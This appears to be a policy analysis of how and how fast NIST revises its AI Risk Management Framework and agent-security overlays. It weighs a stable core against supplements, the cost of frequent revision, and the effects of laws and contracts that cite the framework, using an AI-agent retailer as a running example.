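NIST writes its frameworks with a lot of outside help, which takes time. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) page records how it produced version 1.0:

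| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 29, 2021 | Request for information |
| October 19–21, 2021 | Workshop on the responses |
| December 13, 2021 | Concept paper |
| March 29–31, 2022 | Workshop on the first draft |
| October 18–19, 2022 | Workshop on the second draft |
| January 26, 2023 | Version 1.0 |

NIST took 18 months to develop its framework. ChatGPT was released after the last workshop but before the final version, too late for a third round of comments. A full revision that started in December 2026 and took as long would finish around June 2028, but NIST has already started, so it could finish sooner.

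Supplements go through many of the same steps. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025) lists the planned steps for a profile that applies the agency's cybersecurity framework to AI: a concept paper, two public workshops, an initial public draft, possibly a second draft, and a final version. NIST then added a preliminary draft in December 2025, before the initial public draft, with 45 days for comment, according to the National Law Review.

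Comment periods account for only part of the delay. NIST allowed 39 days for comments on the new draft of its attack taxonomy. Two periods of that length would have taken up less than three of the 18 months spent on version 1.0. Staff also have to read the comments, settle disagreements and rewrite the text. When NIST asked how to secure agents, it received about 400 submissions, which one person would need ten weeks to read at an hour each.

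These steps can also reveal problems that the drafters missed, and a company is more likely to follow a framework if people who run similar systems have tested its advice. Singapore collected feedback after version 1.0 was in use and made many of its improvements in version 1.5. NIST mostly collects comments before it publishes a final text, so users wait longer but face fewer unexpected changes afterwards.

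NIST is trying to speed up formal standards through a pilot called Zero Drafts. NIST asks people which topics matter, writes a concept paper and a draft, revises the draft after further comments, and submits it to a standards body. Starting from a detailed draft may help the standards body finish sooner, but it must still do its own drafting and voting. The first full draft came out in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). It covers documents that describe AI systems to the public, so it won't give the retailer any advice on agents.

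### Staff and competing work

NIST warned in the roadmap it published with version 1.0 that its part in the follow-up work would depend on available resources. The agency has since taken on much more work. In slides presented to its advisory committee in March, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework alongside evaluations of Chinese models, security standards for data centres, a test for detecting deepfakes, and guidelines on agent security. In the same slides, it asked the committee how to recruit AI researchers faster.

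Outside experts do some of the writing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), the new attack taxonomy, has five authors, only two of whom work at NIST. The others come from a university, the company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. Relying on outside experts lets a small team cover a fast-moving subject, but it makes the schedule depend on people with other jobs.

NIST has missed the date it expected to release a draft of its agent overlay. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) quoted Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible, as expecting the draft between late summer and early fall. NIST planned to release the draft overlays one after another, so that it could apply the lessons of each to the next, and to finalise them by 2027. This is sensible for quality, but it puts agents last.

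Pillitteri acknowledged that standards can't keep pace with AI and described the overlays as a basic playbook that companies can build on. If so, a draft with some mistakes in 2026 might be more useful to the retailer than a polished text in 2027.

AI developers can revise their own frameworks without public consultation, but they also need staff to do it. Because they set their own timetables, they can easily have a new model ready before the rules for it. In August 2026, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026), written for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached dangerous thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time while it was still rewriting the framework behind that rating.

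### Political direction

The White House decides much of what NIST works on. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the agency to write a profile for generative AI. NIST published it nine months later, half the time it had spent on the general framework, partly because the profile could reuse the framework's four functions.

According to NIST, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 called for a revision of the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The plan did not call for adding agents, and NIST's notice about the revision, which refers to the plan's instruction, does not mention agents either.

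Most of these deletions would have little effect on the retailer. NIST might, for example, reword Govern 3.1, which recommends that people with diverse backgrounds take part in decisions about risk. The examples of AI methods under Map 2.1 and the general wording on human oversight would stay the same. NIST could therefore publish a version dated 2026 or 2027 with the same gaps on agents as the 2023 version, and a buyer who looks only at the date might assume those gaps had been filled.

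More than 16 months after the instruction, NIST has not published the revision or explained the delay. Deleting a few references should not take that long, so the agency may be planning wider changes, or other tasks may have delayed the work.

Political direction also affects guidance on agents in other ways. The Action Plan named NIST in more than 25 of its roughly 90 recommended actions and led to the May 2026 workshop on AI incidents. The office within NIST that works most closely with AI developers has had three names in about two years. It was first the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and NIST, NSA and CISA now call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

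### A stable core with faster supplements

Many companies that replied to NIST on agent security asked for profiles or overlays instead of a new framework. The trade associations ITI and USTelecom and the research centre CSET took the same position, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. Pillitteri told reporters that the overlays are "not a rip and replace."

The argument is that any organisation has to decide who is responsible for a system, find its risks, test it and respond to failures, whether the system is a loan model or a group of agents. NIST can therefore leave the four functions unchanged and put new material in a profile. Companies can then keep their existing policies and training, and NIST can revise a short profile more often than a framework that serves every sector.

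ExxonMobil and the Berkeley researchers both extended NIST's framework to agents without waiting for NIST, which is some evidence that organisations can adapt the framework themselves. But an oil company and a university research centre have specialists who already understand agents, and adapting the framework would be harder for a retailer without them.

The opposing view is that people tend not to assess what a framework doesn't name. Chmura made a version of this argument about Singapore's framework. The federal definitions of an incident that Anthropic and Microsoft criticised are another example, because they don't fit an agent that causes harm with legitimate access. A company that relied on them could overpay customers for a month without recording an incident.

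This example is also a reason not to leave the core unchanged. The key practices supplied a new definition in October, as a supplement should, but NIST still plans to update its general guidelines on incident response. Until it does, the retailer's answer depends on which document its staff consult.

There is little direct evidence on what companies leave out. Staufer and colleagues found few published safety evaluations of highly autonomous agents, although NIST's framework, which recommends testing, had been available for more than two years by 2025. This is consistent with the view that general advice doesn't lead companies to evaluate agents, but it doesn't prove it, because companies may test without publishing the results, or may ignore even a framework that names agents. NIST's roadmap includes plans to measure how effective the framework is, and the results would help settle the argument.

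### The cost of frequent revision

Each new version creates work for the people who use it. Suppose an employee of the retailer needs 40 hours to compare a new version with the old one, update the company's records and brief other staff. A framework that changed every four months, as Singapore's did once, would take 120 hours a year, compared with an average of ten for one that changed every four years.

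A large bank could easily spare 120 hours, but for a small retailer that is three weeks of one employee's time, which could have gone to checking refunds. Wallsten and Oh Lam observe that compliance costs generally fall harder on smaller firms. Certification adds work, because a company may have to follow the new text and also show an auditor that it does.

The retailer wouldn't need the full 40 hours if each version came with a clear list of changes. It could skip a change to the wording on data centres and spend an afternoon on a new question about hosted models. Short supplements would also help, since a change to one affects only the companies that use that type of system.

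Guidance that appears quickly also tends to leave things out. Singapore published its first version without case studies. The agencies behind the key practices left severity scores and advice on safely testing agents near critical systems for future work. They expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details.

The agencies stated these gaps openly, which makes them easier to accept. A company can use the practices to plan a shutdown drill now and add severity scores later, which is better than having no guidance until every detail is ready. But guidance published quickly shouldn't become a fixed requirement before anyone has tested it, because companies could spend money on controls that the next version drops.

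Neither side's argument requires NIST to rewrite the whole framework. NIST could add a few questions to the Map function about how many agents a system has, what each can change, and who controls the underlying model. Those questions would probably stay useful for years, whichever models or protocols companies adopt. Advice on access keys or message formats will become outdated much sooner, so it belongs in a supplement. This division works only if NIST publishes the supplements, and 16 months after the concept paper, it still has not published an overlay for agents.

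### Laws and contracts that name a framework

Revising a voluntary framework becomes more complicated once a law refers to it. The defence in the Texas AI law depends on the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, so NIST can change the defence by revising the profile.

That could happen for reasons unrelated to agents. The Action Plan's instruction applies to the general framework, but the profile also covers disinformation. If NIST made the same deletions in the profile, a company in Texas could drop disinformation from the risks it manages and still follow the latest version.

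The Texas wording is also a problem for the stable-core approach. If NIST puts its advice on agents in the overlays and leaves the profile unchanged, the document that the law names will still contain little about payments or permissions. A retailer could instead rely on another recognised framework, which the clause also allows, but it might then have to persuade a court that an overlay written only for security qualifies.

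Colorado's replacement of its AI law, by contrast, removes the incentive to follow NIST's framework, even though NIST had issued no new version. Companies that plan around a law's reference to a framework therefore have to track changes to both.

Courts could give a framework weight without any such reference. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a published NIST standard on agent security to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and to be used in federal purchasing and insurance. If a customer sued over a refund system that failed in 2026, the retailer might argue that it had followed NIST's general framework. The customer could reply that newer guidance, from Singapore or the six security agencies, had already recommended testing agents together or restricting what they can access. The court would have to decide which guidance a careful retailer should have known about.

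Legislators and companies can refer to a framework in several ways, and each handles revision differently:

| Wording | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The most recent version | Users get improvements automatically | Obligations can change without a vote or a negotiation |
| A named edition, with its date | Everyone knows what applies | The advice may become outdated |
| Any recognised framework | A company can choose one that covers its system | It may have to defend its choice |

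In a three-year contract with the company that hosts its model, the retailer could name a dated edition of the framework and agree to review the terms within 60 days of a new one. It should also require a review whenever the host replaces the model or the retailer gives an agent a new tool, since either could happen several times before NIST publishes its next edition.
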